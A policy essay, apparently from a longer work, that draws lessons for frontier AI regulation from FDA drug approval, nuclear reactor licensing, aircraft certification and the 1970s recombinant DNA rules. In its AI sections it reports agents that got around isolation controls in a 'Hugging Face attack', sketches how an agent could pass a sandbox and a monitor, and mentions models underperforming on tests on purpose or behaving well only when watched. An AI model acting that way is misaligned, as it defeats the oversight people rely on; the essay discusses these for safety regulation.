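*Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (Castro, 2026) points out that companies often develop models in months, while federal safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026) argues that the FDA has held back promising medicines and that a similar system would hold back AI. The studies of drug approval support this objection. But drug approval takes years largely because clinical trials do, and testers can run a model through thousands of tasks in days. A review of an AI model could therefore be much faster if the regulator had enough staff, though a unit of 30 people would probably be too small.

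Companies can also release a model in stages. Anthropic first gave Mythos to a small group of partner companies, which is a little like a clinical trial and leaves the decision about a wider release for later.

Cost is a separate problem because, AEI warns, expensive compliance would favor established companies. A review that cost a billion dollars would exclude almost every start-up. Hinton's comparison also includes no reason why testing a model should cost as much as testing a drug.

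The second objection is political favoritism. Castro fears that an administration could delay or reshape the products of companies it dislikes. The Fable episode shows that the danger is real, although it happened without a formal approval system. According to Londoño, the government based its restrictions on verbal evidence and published no standard for what would make the model safe, and Anthropic had to negotiate in private to get the restrictions lifted. The complaint that led to them came from another private company. Carpenter (2024) suggested in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, an early draft of the paper with Ezell, that AI companies might end up monitoring each other. They have the expertise, but a regulator who relies on them has to allow for what they may gain from a rival's trouble.

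Londoño opposes an FDA for AI and says the FDA itself has sometimes imposed extra reviews for political reasons. But he concedes that an established agency has to give technical grounds, follow known procedures and answer to Congress, and concludes that the White House's informal approach may be worse. This part of his argument supports a statute with published tests and a right of appeal, rather than leaving the decision to officials' discretion.

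Opponents also object on free speech grounds. Castro regards AI models as information products, more like publications than drugs, and the First Amendment generally bars officials from requiring permission to publish. The James Madison Institute, a think tank, warns that an administration that controls releases could extract concessions from AI companies and use them to restrict speech.

The concern is strongest for a chatbot's answers about politics and weaker for a model's ability to break into a server, because a law against hacking does not restrict anyone's opinions. Lawmakers could reduce the conflict by allowing a regulator to consider only a model's specified dangerous abilities, not the views expressed in its answers. Even then, a company might change its model's political answers to please the officials who decide when the model can be released.

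Castro's last objection is that an American approval requirement would not stop foreign companies from publishing powerful models online. Carpenter and Ezell agree that differences between countries could undermine approval. They also describe the encouraging precedent of European drug regulation, which was once laxer than American regulation but later moved toward it. But customs officers can't stop a download the way they can stop a shipment of unapproved pills.

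The FDA developed its methods over most of a century, as pharmacology and statistics improved. Carpenter and Ezell suggest starting AI regulation with lighter rules, such as registration and incident reporting, and learning from them. They acknowledge that this could fail if the worst harm came early and was hard to recover from. Hinton guesses that things could become much worse within one or two years. If he is right, there is no time to develop methods as slowly as the FDA did. Congress could still require developers to report their tests immediately and give a regulator a veto based on the few dangers, such as hacking, for which useful tests already exist.

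## Nuclear power, aviation and the acceptable chance of an accident

A company can test a drug on thousands of patients before selling it, but nobody can test enough reactors or airliners to measure how often a design will have a serious accident. Regulators of nuclear power and aviation have instead set numerical targets for the chance of an accident, and engineers use calculations to argue that a design meets them. Airlines fly so much that errors in these calculations soon appear, but nuclear engineers had very little operating experience to check theirs against, and their estimates varied enormously for two decades.

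### Licensing reactors before any accident

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The main reason, according to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), was fear of losing the American lead to other countries, especially the Soviet Union. One member of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency in charge, had spoken of a "nuclear power race". Congress still required a license for every reactor despite this race, whereas Trump later cited a race with adversaries in his order against state AI laws.

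Before companies built the first commercial reactors, the harm from a reactor accident was only partly hypothetical. X-rays and radium had injured people for decades, and the effects of the Hiroshima bomb were well known. Officials understood how radiation kills, but they had no commercial operating record from which to estimate how often a reactor would release it.

The Act required two decisions about each plant. The AEC could permit construction if it had "reasonable assurance" that the plant would not pose an undue risk to the public. Before loading fuel, the company had to show that the finished plant fully met the safety requirements. Designs differed so much that the AEC judged each one separately.

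This let companies start building before anyone had answered all the safety questions. In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a much less familiar design, within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's expert committee reported that it had too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public. The AEC issued a "conditional" permit anyway, by three votes to one. One commissioner said that waiting for the answers might delay a very important program. The chairman had already told Congress that he would attend the groundbreaking. In 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the reactor's coolant and some of the fuel melted, though without a dangerous release of radiation.

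The AEC had to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it. Walker and Wellock don't think it neglected safety, but they write that its officials more readily assumed that the safety problems would be solved than that companies would build reactors. Congress separated the two jobs in 1974 and gave regulation to a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

### A worst case without a probability

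The AEC's advisers at first dealt with their ignorance by keeping people away from reactors. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, gives their formula for the distance in miles as 0.01 × √P, where P is the reactor's power in kilowatts. A 250-megawatt reactor needed 5 miles, and a large modern reactor, which produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat, would need about 17.

The formula soon proved unworkable, even at the remote government site at Hanford, and engineers relied more on strong containment buildings and backup systems. They designed plants to withstand a list of "credible" accidents, such as a loss of outside power, but not events they considered incredible, such as a meteor strike.

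In 1957, while Congress was considering the Price-Anderson Act, Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated the damage from a hypothetical reactor accident. Its report, WASH-740, assumed that the reactor lost its coolant and that both the emergency cooling and the containment failed. The reactor was small by today's standards and stood 30 miles upwind of a major city. The accident could cause up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in damage, according to the antinuclear newsletter Nuclear Monitor (2007).

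The AEC polled experts, who put the probability at about one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). Multiplying this by the estimated number of deaths from an accident gives an average of 0.0034 deaths a year for each reactor. But the AEC admitted that nobody knew the true probability.

Later attempts to calculate the chance of a major accident went badly, as Wellock (2021) recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. In the mid-1960s one contractor used the little operating data available and could say only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation. A second estimate, which mixed data with judgment, ranged from once in 100 million years to once in 10 quadrillion. The highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of 20 trillion. The AEC didn't publish these estimates, or a new worst-case estimate of perhaps 45,000 deaths,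 until an opponent's lawyer threatened to sue in 1973.

People who debate extinction from AI face the same difficulty. But the AEC's engineers had the advantage of being able to go through a reactor's design and ask how each part might fail.

### Event trees and fault trees

They had a pressing reason to do so after 1966, when experts realized that a melted core in the larger reactors then under review might break through its containment. They could no longer argue that even the worst accident would release nothing, so they had to argue that a severe accident was too unlikely to worry about, which meant estimating its probability.

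In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, to lead a study that eventually employed nearly 60 experts. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published it in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, known as WASH-1400. Rasmussen's team combined event tree and fault tree diagrams. An event tree starts with an initial fault, such as a broken pipe, and branches each time a safety system works or fails. A fault tree works backward from the failure of one system to the broken parts, power cuts and human mistakes that could cause it.

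The frequency of an accident at the end of a branch is

F = f × p₁ × p₂ × …

where f is how often the initial fault occurs each year, and each p is the chance that the next safeguard fails, given everything that has already gone wrong.

E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's expert committee, had made a simple calculation of this kind in 1969. About once a year, a typical reactor has a disturbance, such as a loss of feedwater, that requires it to shut down quickly. Epler estimated that the shutdown system fails about once in 1,000 attempts. Each reactor would therefore have a disturbance without a shutdown about once in 1,000 years, and a country with 1,000 reactors would have about one a year. General Electric put the odds of such a failure below one in 400 trillion. Epler had allowed for causes that disable several backups together, such as a manufacturing defect that had disabled the shutdown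 relays at a West German reactor.

Suppose a small pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, either of two pumps can then cool the reactor, and each pump fails one time in 100.

| Assumption | Chance that cooling fails | Frequency of core damage per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| The pumps fail independently | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| A tenth of each pump's failures have a cause that disables both | About 1 in 900 | About 1 in 900,000 |
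| In addition, operators shut off the cooling by mistake one time in 100 | About 1 in 90 | About 1 in 90,000 |

Each pump's reliability is the same in all three rows. A shared defect and a human mistake make core damage more than 100 times as likely, and an analyst can easily leave out both.

In May 1973, before he had done much of this work, Rasmussen told the AEC to expect the probability of a serious accident to be about one in a million. His team's draft a year later put the probability of a core melt at one in 17,000 per reactor-year. According to Wellock, the main dangers were small leaks, human error and failures with a common cause, rather than the dramatic failures regulators had concentrated on.

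The AEC had hoped the study would reassure the public, and the study's summary compared the risk of nuclear accidents favorably with the risks of fires, plane crashes and earthquakes. Critics objected that estimates of plane crash risk come from long experience, while Rasmussen's figures were very uncertain. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and agreed that the study's peer review had been inadequate.

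### What Three Mile Island revealed

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and coolant escaped. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the instruments confused the operators, who reduced it to a trickle, and about half the core melted. The containment held, and less than 20 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, out of 66 million in the reactor. Walker and Wellock report that studies over two decades found no increase in cancer attributable to the accident.

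By 1979, American power reactors had run for fewer than 500 reactor-years in total. If the chance of a core melt was one in a million per reactor-year, the chance of seeing one by then was at most about 1 in 2,000. At WASH-1400's estimate of one in 17,000, it was about 3 percent. The accident was therefore strong evidence against the old belief and much weaker evidence against WASH-1400. The study had also identified the right kind of accident, a small leak made worse by human error, although the rules still concentrated on large pipe breaks. Its ranking of dangers was more useful than its estimate of total risk, because missing an accident sequence can make the total far too low without invalidating the weaknesses already found.

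Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had collected the reports and passed them on. The NRC created an office to study operating data, tightened the training of operators and stationed at least two inspectors at each site. It also began to estimate how close each incident had come to disaster by calculating the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed. In 2002, for example, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid. The NRC estimated the chance of core damage that year at roughly 6 in 1,000. To punish an AI company for a near miss, as Gabriel Weil proposes, a court would need a similar estimate.

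The method still depends on what analysts are willing to consider, because a fault tree that omits a hazard such as a large wave will understate the risk even if the arithmetic is correct. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, complained that risk studies assume workers make far fewer mistakes than they do in practice. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami flooded the backup generators of several reactors. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found Japanese nuclear institutions had encouraged the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge.

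In 1986 the NRC adopted a formal safety goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of accidental death for people living close to a plant. If about 5 people in 10,000 die in accidents each year, this allows an extra risk of one in 2 million a year. The NRC set a similar goal for cancer.

Engineers usually work with simpler targets. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan list these as less than one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years and less than one large radioactive release per million reactor-years. Behrens and Özcan call the targets requirements, but the NRC uses them mainly as guidance for its rules and decisions.

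Experience can't confirm the stricter figure. To be 95 percent confident that an event happens less than once in a million reactor-years, a regulator would need about 3 million reactor-years without one. The world's reactors have accumulated about 20,000. In that time at least five power reactors have suffered severe core melts (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima), or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. That rate is higher than the American target, although the Chernobyl reactor had a very different design.

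### What nuclear caution cost

Willard Libby, an AEC commissioner, warned in 1955 that unnecessary regulation could kill nuclear power before it was born, and many people now think it nearly did. In 1990 the physicist Bernard Cohen argued that regulators had quadrupled the cost of an American plant, after allowing for inflation, by repeatedly tightening the rules. New rules often applied to plants already under construction, so workers had to tear out finished parts while the owners paid interest on their loans.

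There is also evidence of other causes. Costs were rising steeply well before Three Mile Island. In a 2020 study of American plants, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed most of the increase between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs, such as engineering and supervision, and found that construction workers had become much less productive. Regulation contributed to this too, because safety rules require supervision and paperwork, but it is hard to tell how much. South Korea regulated its reactors and still reduced costs by building similar designs repeatedly. The two newest reactors at Vogtle, Georgia, cost more than $30 billion, roughly twice the original estimate, although the NRC had approved the project before most of the delays. I think regulation explains part of the cost, and unstable rules probably raised costs more than strict ones did.

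Closing reactors can also cause deaths. Germany shut eight soon after Fukushima and later closed the rest. In a 2019 working paper, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data on power plants to estimate what would have happened if the closed reactors had kept running. They found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity, and that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. They put the total cost at about $12 billion a year, but lowered it to between €3 billion and €8 billion in the version published in 2022.

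A rough calculation suggests that the danger from the reactors was smaller. About ten of them had closed by the end of 2017. If each had a severe accident once every 4,000 years, the worldwide rate so far, together they would have one every 400 years on average. The closures would save lives overall only if that accident killed at least about 440,000 people. Estimates of the eventual deaths from Chernobyl mostly range from 4,000 to 60,000.

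The comparison leaves out radioactive waste and the land that people might have to abandon. It also depends on Germany's choice to close reactors before coal plants. But it supports Sunstein's warning about replacing nuclear power with coal.

The United States has been trying to license reactors faster. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, and to propose a wholesale revision of its rules by February 2026 and complete it by November 2026. He complained that the agency tried to protect Americans from the most remote risks without considering the drawbacks of doing so. He told it to weigh the benefits of nuclear power for the economy and national security, and to reconsider the assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation does some harm. The dispute over that assumption is much like the one over low levels of benzene.

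Germany's experience supports counting those benefits. The AEC's history is a warning about the method, because officials who must deliver reactors quickly have a reason to assume that unresolved safety questions will turn out well, and a deadline is riskier for a new design than for a familiar one.

### An industry that asked for regulation

Aviation rules followed fatal crashes. A passenger died in a crash of one of the Wright brothers' airplanes in 1908, and by the 1920s flying's reputation for danger was keeping customers away. Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926 at the industry's urging, according to *The Federal Aviation Administration* (2020), a short online history. Industry leaders believed airplanes would never reach their commercial potential unless the federal government improved safety. The Act let the Secretary of Commerce license pilots, certify aircraft and enforce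 traffic rules.

The first regulations required owners to inspect an aircraft in detail after every 100 hours of flight and allowed federal officers to examine it at any time (General Aviation News, 2011). In 1928 the agency won the industry's most prestigious award. According to the citation, commercial flying could not have progressed so far without federal airways. This praise came from people who benefited, and government airmail contracts and Charles Lindbergh's flight to Paris also helped the business grow. But it shows that companies sometimes want regulation, when customers can't tell a safe product from a dangerous one and one company's crash frightens everyone's passengers.

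An aircraft manufacturer today needs a type certificate, which approves a design. To get one, the manufacturer agrees with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on which rules apply, then shows through analysis, ground tests and flight tests that the design complies. The FAA separately approves the factory's production system and each finished aircraft. Any significant change to the design needs further approval.

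The best-known target is that each type of failure that would destroy an aircraft should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers derived it from past accident rates. Airliners had once suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. The engineers assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the risk equally among them, which gave one in a billion hours for each. The total for the aircraft can therefore be 100 times higher than the target. A further rule bars any design in which a single fault could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the fault is.

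No manufacturer can test for such a rare event. It would take 3 billion hours without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the rate is low enough, which is decades of flying by all the world's airliners. Engineers instead calculate the figure from the failure rates of parts, much as Rasmussen did. But they know those rates far better than he did, because thousands of aircraft use similar parts every day.

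Software does not wear out, so it has no comparable failure rate, and aviation regulators instead control how engineers write it. Under the standard DO-178C, which Kierans and colleagues recommend as a model for AI, engineers must trace each requirement through the code to a test, and auditors can check the records. The tests are more demanding when a fault could do more harm. A neural network fits this standard poorly, because its behavior comes from training and engineers can't match each of its billions of numerical weights to a requirement.

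### Learning from crashes and near misses

When an American airliner crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates. The board is independent of the FAA and can recommend rules but not impose them, so it is free to criticize the FAA. It investigates to prevent future accidents, and plaintiffs suing for damages may not use its reports as evidence. Pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA's confidential system, and the FAA usually waives penalties for accidental violations they report. California's investigators had to use subpoenas to seek similar information from OpenAI.

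The FAA also writes "special conditions" for aircraft designs with novel features that its existing rules don't adequately cover. These conditions must provide the same level of safety as the existing rules. This is a modest kind of exceptionalism, because the novel feature gets an extra rule while the rest of aviation law continues to apply. *Lessons from the Past for Regulating AI* (2024), which uses commercial flight as one of three precedents, asks whether AI's risks need an entirely new framework or whether existing principles can deal with some of them. A system like special conditions could add rules for the new risks and keep existing principles for the rest.

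Boeing's 787 showed how this can work even when the calculations are wrong. Boeing wanted to use large lithium-ion batteries, which can overheat and burn, and in 2007 the FAA issued special conditions for them. Boeing calculated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013 two batteries failed within ten days, when the whole fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. If Boeing's estimate had been right, the chance of two or more failures in that time would have been about 1 in 20,000. Nobody had died, but the FAA grounded the aircraft until Boeing had redesigned the battery and enclosed it in a steel box.

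### The 737 MAX

The FAA was much slower to act on Boeing's 737 MAX. A crash off Indonesia in October 2018 killed 189 people, and one in Ethiopia the following March killed 157. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered a program called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

MCAS relied on one sensor, although the aircraft had two. Boeing's engineers had classified an MCAS malfunction as less than catastrophic, partly because they assumed that pilots would respond correctly within about four seconds. One of the company's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator, and the result was catastrophic. The engineers made the same kind of error as an analyst who stops at the second row of the table above and leaves out human mistakes.

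The FAA missed this partly because it had delegated much of the work. The law allows it to authorize a manufacturer's employees to check compliance on its behalf, and an FAA office of fewer than 50 people supervised about 1,500 such employees at Boeing. During development, Boeing increased MCAS's maximum movement of the tail from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. An international panel of regulators later found that Boeing had not kept the FAA adequately informed of such changes and that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete system. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived FAA officials about MCAS, which was left out of the training requirements and manuals as a result.

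Delegation makes sense because the company's engineers know the design best, but it becomes dangerous when the company also decides which facts the regulator hears. Boeing wanted to avoid requiring simulator training for pilots, which would have made the aircraft harder to sell, so it had a reason to present MCAS as a minor change.

After the first crash, FAA staff estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency reminded pilots how to respond to a malfunction and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The second crash came four months after the first. In 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and gave the FAA more control over the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf.

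### What frontier AI shares with reactors and aircraft

Behrens and Özcan want governments to set risk thresholds for advanced AI, as they do in other dangerous industries. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of defined harms and acceptable risks as the first of several gaps. Someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable, but a numerical limit is useful only if people can estimate whether a system meets it.

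An acceptable chance of an accident also needs a unit. Regulators count reactor accidents per year of operation and aircraft failures per hour of flight, but there is no agreed unit for AI. A low rate per task can still mean escapes every day. If an agent breaks out of its assigned environment once in a million tasks, a company that runs ten million tasks a day would average ten escapes a day.

The calculations work best when engineers know how a system can fail. They know a good deal about the failures that let AI agents break into computers. They could draw an event tree in which an agent attempts an attack, the barrier around the agent fails, the monitoring software misses the attack, and the target's defenses fail. If each of the three safeguards failed one time in 100, one attempt in a million would succeed.

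The weak point is the assumption that safeguards fail independently. If the monitor is a copy of the model it monitors, the two may share a blind spot, like pumps with the same defect. Unlike a broken pump, an agent can also search for a way around several safeguards. Human attackers can too, which is why analysts find it much harder to estimate the probability of sabotage at a nuclear plant than that of a burst pipe. Nobody can yet list the main ways people could lose control of a much more capable system, let alone estimate their probabilities.

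The figures also stay valid only while the design is stable. Boeing's 737 first flew in 1967, and decades of flights gave engineers good data on most of its parts. MCAS was dangerous partly because it was new and was expanded during development. AI companies replace whole models within months. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) notes that in 2024 OpenAI rated its model GPT-4o low risk for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but rated o1, released that December, medium risk. An accident rate measured on one model may therefore be a poor guide to the next, though records of how earlier models failed still help testers decide what to look for.

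AI most resembles aviation in how many small failures it produces. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents got around controls meant to isolate them, though they had not been instructed to attack the company. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* cites its investigation of this and other incidents as evidence that the whole industry needs stronger safety and security standards. Like the 787's battery failures, the attack showed, before anyone died, that engineers had overestimated a safeguard. But other companies can learn from such cases only if someone collects the details, which the nuclear industry failed to do before Three Mile Island. The British committee also listed mandatory incident reporting among the missing rules.

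Small failures teach less about a catastrophe with a different cause. A smoking battery is an early form of the failure that burns down an aircraft, and an agent that breaks out of a test may be an early form of one that causes serious damage. But today's incidents may reveal little about a future system that behaves well only while it is being watched.

Regulators can adopt safety practices from nuclear power and aviation even where those industries' numerical limits on the chance of an accident don't carry over. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades the safety policies of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. A good grade means that a company has promised to manage risk in an orderly way, but it doesn't measure how large the risk is. Aviation regulators accept a similar limitation when they judge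 software by how engineers wrote it rather than by how likely it is to fail.

### The hazard-level proposal of November 2026

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an American proposal published in November 2026, borrows from nuclear regulation without requiring an accident probability. Federal agencies would sort AI models into hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and set safeguards for each level. They would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. The proposal bases the levels on the Department of Energy's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes.

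The Department of Energy sorts its facilities mainly by how much radioactive material they hold and how far the harm could spread if it escaped. A building whose contents could endanger the public outside the site belongs in the highest category, even if an escape is very unlikely. This approach is closer to WASH-740, which described a worst case, than to WASH-1400, which estimated how often one would happen. The approach suits AI better for now, because testers can measure whether a model can write a working cyberattack long before anyone can estimate how often it will be involved in one.

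A model's abilities are harder to measure than a quantity of plutonium, which officials can weigh. Test results can vary with the effort testers put into drawing those abilities out, and a model might perform worse on purpose. Loss of control is the hardest category to measure, since it depends on what a system tends to do as well as what it can do. An agency could probably publish usable levels for hacking ability within six months. For loss of control, it might have to start with rough indicators, such as whether a model can copy itself to other computers or disable monitoring, and revise them often.

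The second part of the proposal would place federal examiners inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to the models and facilities. They would review safeguards during development, including during tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack. Their role would resemble that of the NRC's resident inspectors, whereas under the arrangement that failed at Boeing, the company's own employees acted for the government. Regulators would have their own source of information, but the examiners would need enough technical skill to notice when a small change, like the one to MCAS, has made a system more dangerous.

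The proposal would also require independent testing of AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions. Contractors would have to disclose known risks and serious incidents. They could face civil liability if they knowingly concealed serious risks or recklessly ignored warnings, but might not if they made an honest mistake. That limit could encourage companies to report problems, as the FAA's treatment of honest mistakes encourages pilots to report theirs.

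## Genetic engineering: rules made before any harm

Genetic engineering is the closest precedent for regulating a harm that nobody has observed. In 1974, molecular biologists halted some of their own experiments, although genetic engineering had not hurt anyone and they could only guess at how it might. By contrast, officials already knew how radiation kills when companies built the first power reactors.

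### The pause of 1974

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. By 1973 they could insert a foreign gene into bacteria, which then copied it as they multiplied. The usual host was *E. coli*. Some strains live in the human gut and exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease, so a dangerous gene might spread if it left the laboratory. Scientists at a conference that year asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the problem.

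In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), a letter to *Science*, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, some of which cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They asked scientists only to think carefully before doing the same with DNA from animals. They admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that their requests might prevent some worthwhile research.

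Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It probably helped that the request was narrow and that Berg's group had called for an international meeting early the next year. About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center in California. Lawyers also attended and warned the scientists that injured laboratory workers could sue.

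Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, reported the outcome. Most of the work should resume, behind barriers that matched the estimated danger as closely as possible. They proposed four levels:

| Estimated risk | Example of an experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking |
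| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets |
| Moderate | Inserting DNA from mammals into bacteria | Gloves, negative air pressure, bacteria that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Making a virulent human pathogen resistant to more antibiotics | Airlocks, showers, filtered or incinerated exhaust air |

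Some experiments still had to wait, including any that used toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. Berg and colleagues conceded the first estimates of risk would be largely intuitive. They expected to revise these estimates and said protection should be stricter at the beginning.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines. According to an account that year by the biochemist Maxine Singer, NIH director Donald Fredrickson announced them in June 1976, after a committee had worked on them for a year and a half. The guidelines banned the deliberate release of engineered organisms. For some experiments, they also required a weakened strain in which no more than one cell in 100 million could maintain the inserted DNA outside the laboratory. If someone spilled a billion such cells, at most ten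 could do so.

### How the rules loosened

The Asilomar scientists had asked for research on whether laboratory bacteria could survive in the outside world, and others carried it out. In Britain, volunteers swallowed K-12, the strain of *E. coli* that most laboratories used, and it soon died out in their guts. Specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 and concluded that inserted DNA was very unlikely to turn K-12 into a germ that could cause an epidemic. At the NIH, Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and colleagues tested one of the original fears directly by putting the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumors in mice, into K-12 and exposing mice to the bacteria. In 1979 they reported that the viral DNA was far less infectious in this form than as an ordinary virus.

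The NIH issued looser guidelines at the end of 1978, after a long struggle that Fredrickson recounts in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*. In January 1980 the agency lowered the physical containment required for many experiments with K-12, a strain used in about 80 percent of all studies, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). Most cloning in K-12 is now exempt from the guidelines, but the University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) explains that the exemption excludes DNA from the most dangerous pathogens.

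Because the rules were graded, officials could move one type of experiment down a level without revising the rules for the rest. A standing advisory committee discussed each proposed change and the public comments in open session before the director decided. The NIH could also enforce the guidelines without a new law, because it paid for the research. Tennessee Tech's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2014) still describes compliance as mandatory for every institution that receives NIH money for such work. Members of Congress introduced bills in 1977 and 1978 that would have put controls into statute, but none passed. This probably made the later changes easier, since an agency can revise its funding conditions faster than Congress can amend a law.

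Companies that took no NIH money did not have to follow its guidelines. In July 1976, Senators Jacob Javits and Edward Kennedy urged President Ford to make sure that everyone followed them, and companies generally did so voluntarily.

The rules hindered research while they lasted. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's team from Harvard traveled to Porton Down, a former germ-warfare laboratory in England, to work on the human insulin gene, because the American guidelines required such strict containment for human DNA. Scientists working with the new company Genentech instead built the gene chemically, since the guidelines were more lenient about synthetic DNA, and they succeeded first. Regulators approved Genentech's insulin in 1982, so patients did not wait long, but scientists had already found that they could avoid a rule by changing their method.

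Nobody has traced an epidemic to recombinant DNA research. That doesn't show the early caution was unnecessary, because the containment may have helped. The experiments on K-12 are better evidence of whether it was needed, and the delay was useful because people learned from them while it lasted.

### Scientists as their own regulators

Scientists called for the pause, wrote the Asilomar statement and at first dominated the NIH committee. According to the Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies*, participants were glad to have avoided government oversight. Blue and Hogan, in *Getting democracy wrong*, criticize this scientist-led model and its later use for AI, when researchers and executives endorsed principles also named after Asilomar.

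Researchers who regulate their own work have a reason to find it safe. In this case they seem to have erred toward caution, at least about the K-12 strain of E. coli, but outsiders had little say in which dangers to consider.

The public gained some influence later. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents reviewed them. The panel let the work proceed with extra precautions. In December 1978 the NIH committee gained 14 members, six of whom were not biologists. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, is therefore right that scientists did not hold "unilateral sway" over the technology.

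The Asilomar statement's narrow scope was a more serious weakness. It covers accidents but not biological weapons, changes to human genes or who would profit from the technology. The organizers had left weapons and human genetic engineering off the agenda to focus the meeting on laboratory safety, which probably helped it reach agreement in a few days. But in 1974 the Soviet Union had set up Biopreparat, a secret weapons program behind a civilian front. Its scientists, who were not bound by American grant conditions, went on to engineer antibiotic-resistant bacteria, one of the things Berg's letter had asked scientists not to do.

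### One trait, made in two ways

When companies wanted to plant engineered crops outdoors, regulators had to decide whether to judge a plant by its traits, regardless of how it was made, or to apply special rules to every plant made by a particular method.

The White House chose mainly the first approach in its Coordinated Framework of 1986. Congress passed no new statute, and the Department of Agriculture (USDA), the EPA and the FDA would apply existing laws on plant pests, pesticides and food. The European Community chose the second in a 1990 directive on genetically modified organisms (GMOs), which the EU replaced in 2001. The directive required a risk assessment and official consent before anyone released a plant containing inserted DNA. It exempted mutagenesis, in which breeders expose seeds or cells to chemicals or radiation and select useful mutants. EU Law Analysis (2018) suggests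 the reason was the method's long record of safe use.

Herbicide tolerance in rapeseed (called canola in North America) shows how the two systems worked. Farmers can spray herbicide on a tolerant crop to kill the weeds around it. Monsanto produced Roundup Ready canola by transferring genes that protect the plant from glyphosate. Other breeders treated rapeseed cells with a mutagenic chemical and selected plants that survived imidazolinones, a different group of herbicides. Companies sell these plants as Clearfield. Canada is a useful comparison because it reviews any plant with a novel trait.

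| Herbicide-tolerant rapeseed | United States | Canada | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundup Ready (gene transfer) | USDA reviewed it and cleared it for planting in 1999 | Reviewed as a plant with a novel trait | Authorized for import and processing, but not for planting |
| Clearfield (chemical mutagenesis) | No USDA biotechnology review | Reviewed as a plant with a novel trait | Exempt from the GMO rules, so farmers may plant it |

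American practice was less product-based than its reputation suggests. The USDA's authority came from laws against plant pests, so it reviewed engineered plants if they contained DNA from a pest. Most did, because developers usually inserted the new genes using a soil bacterium that infects plants. Only Canada treated the two kinds of rapeseed alike.

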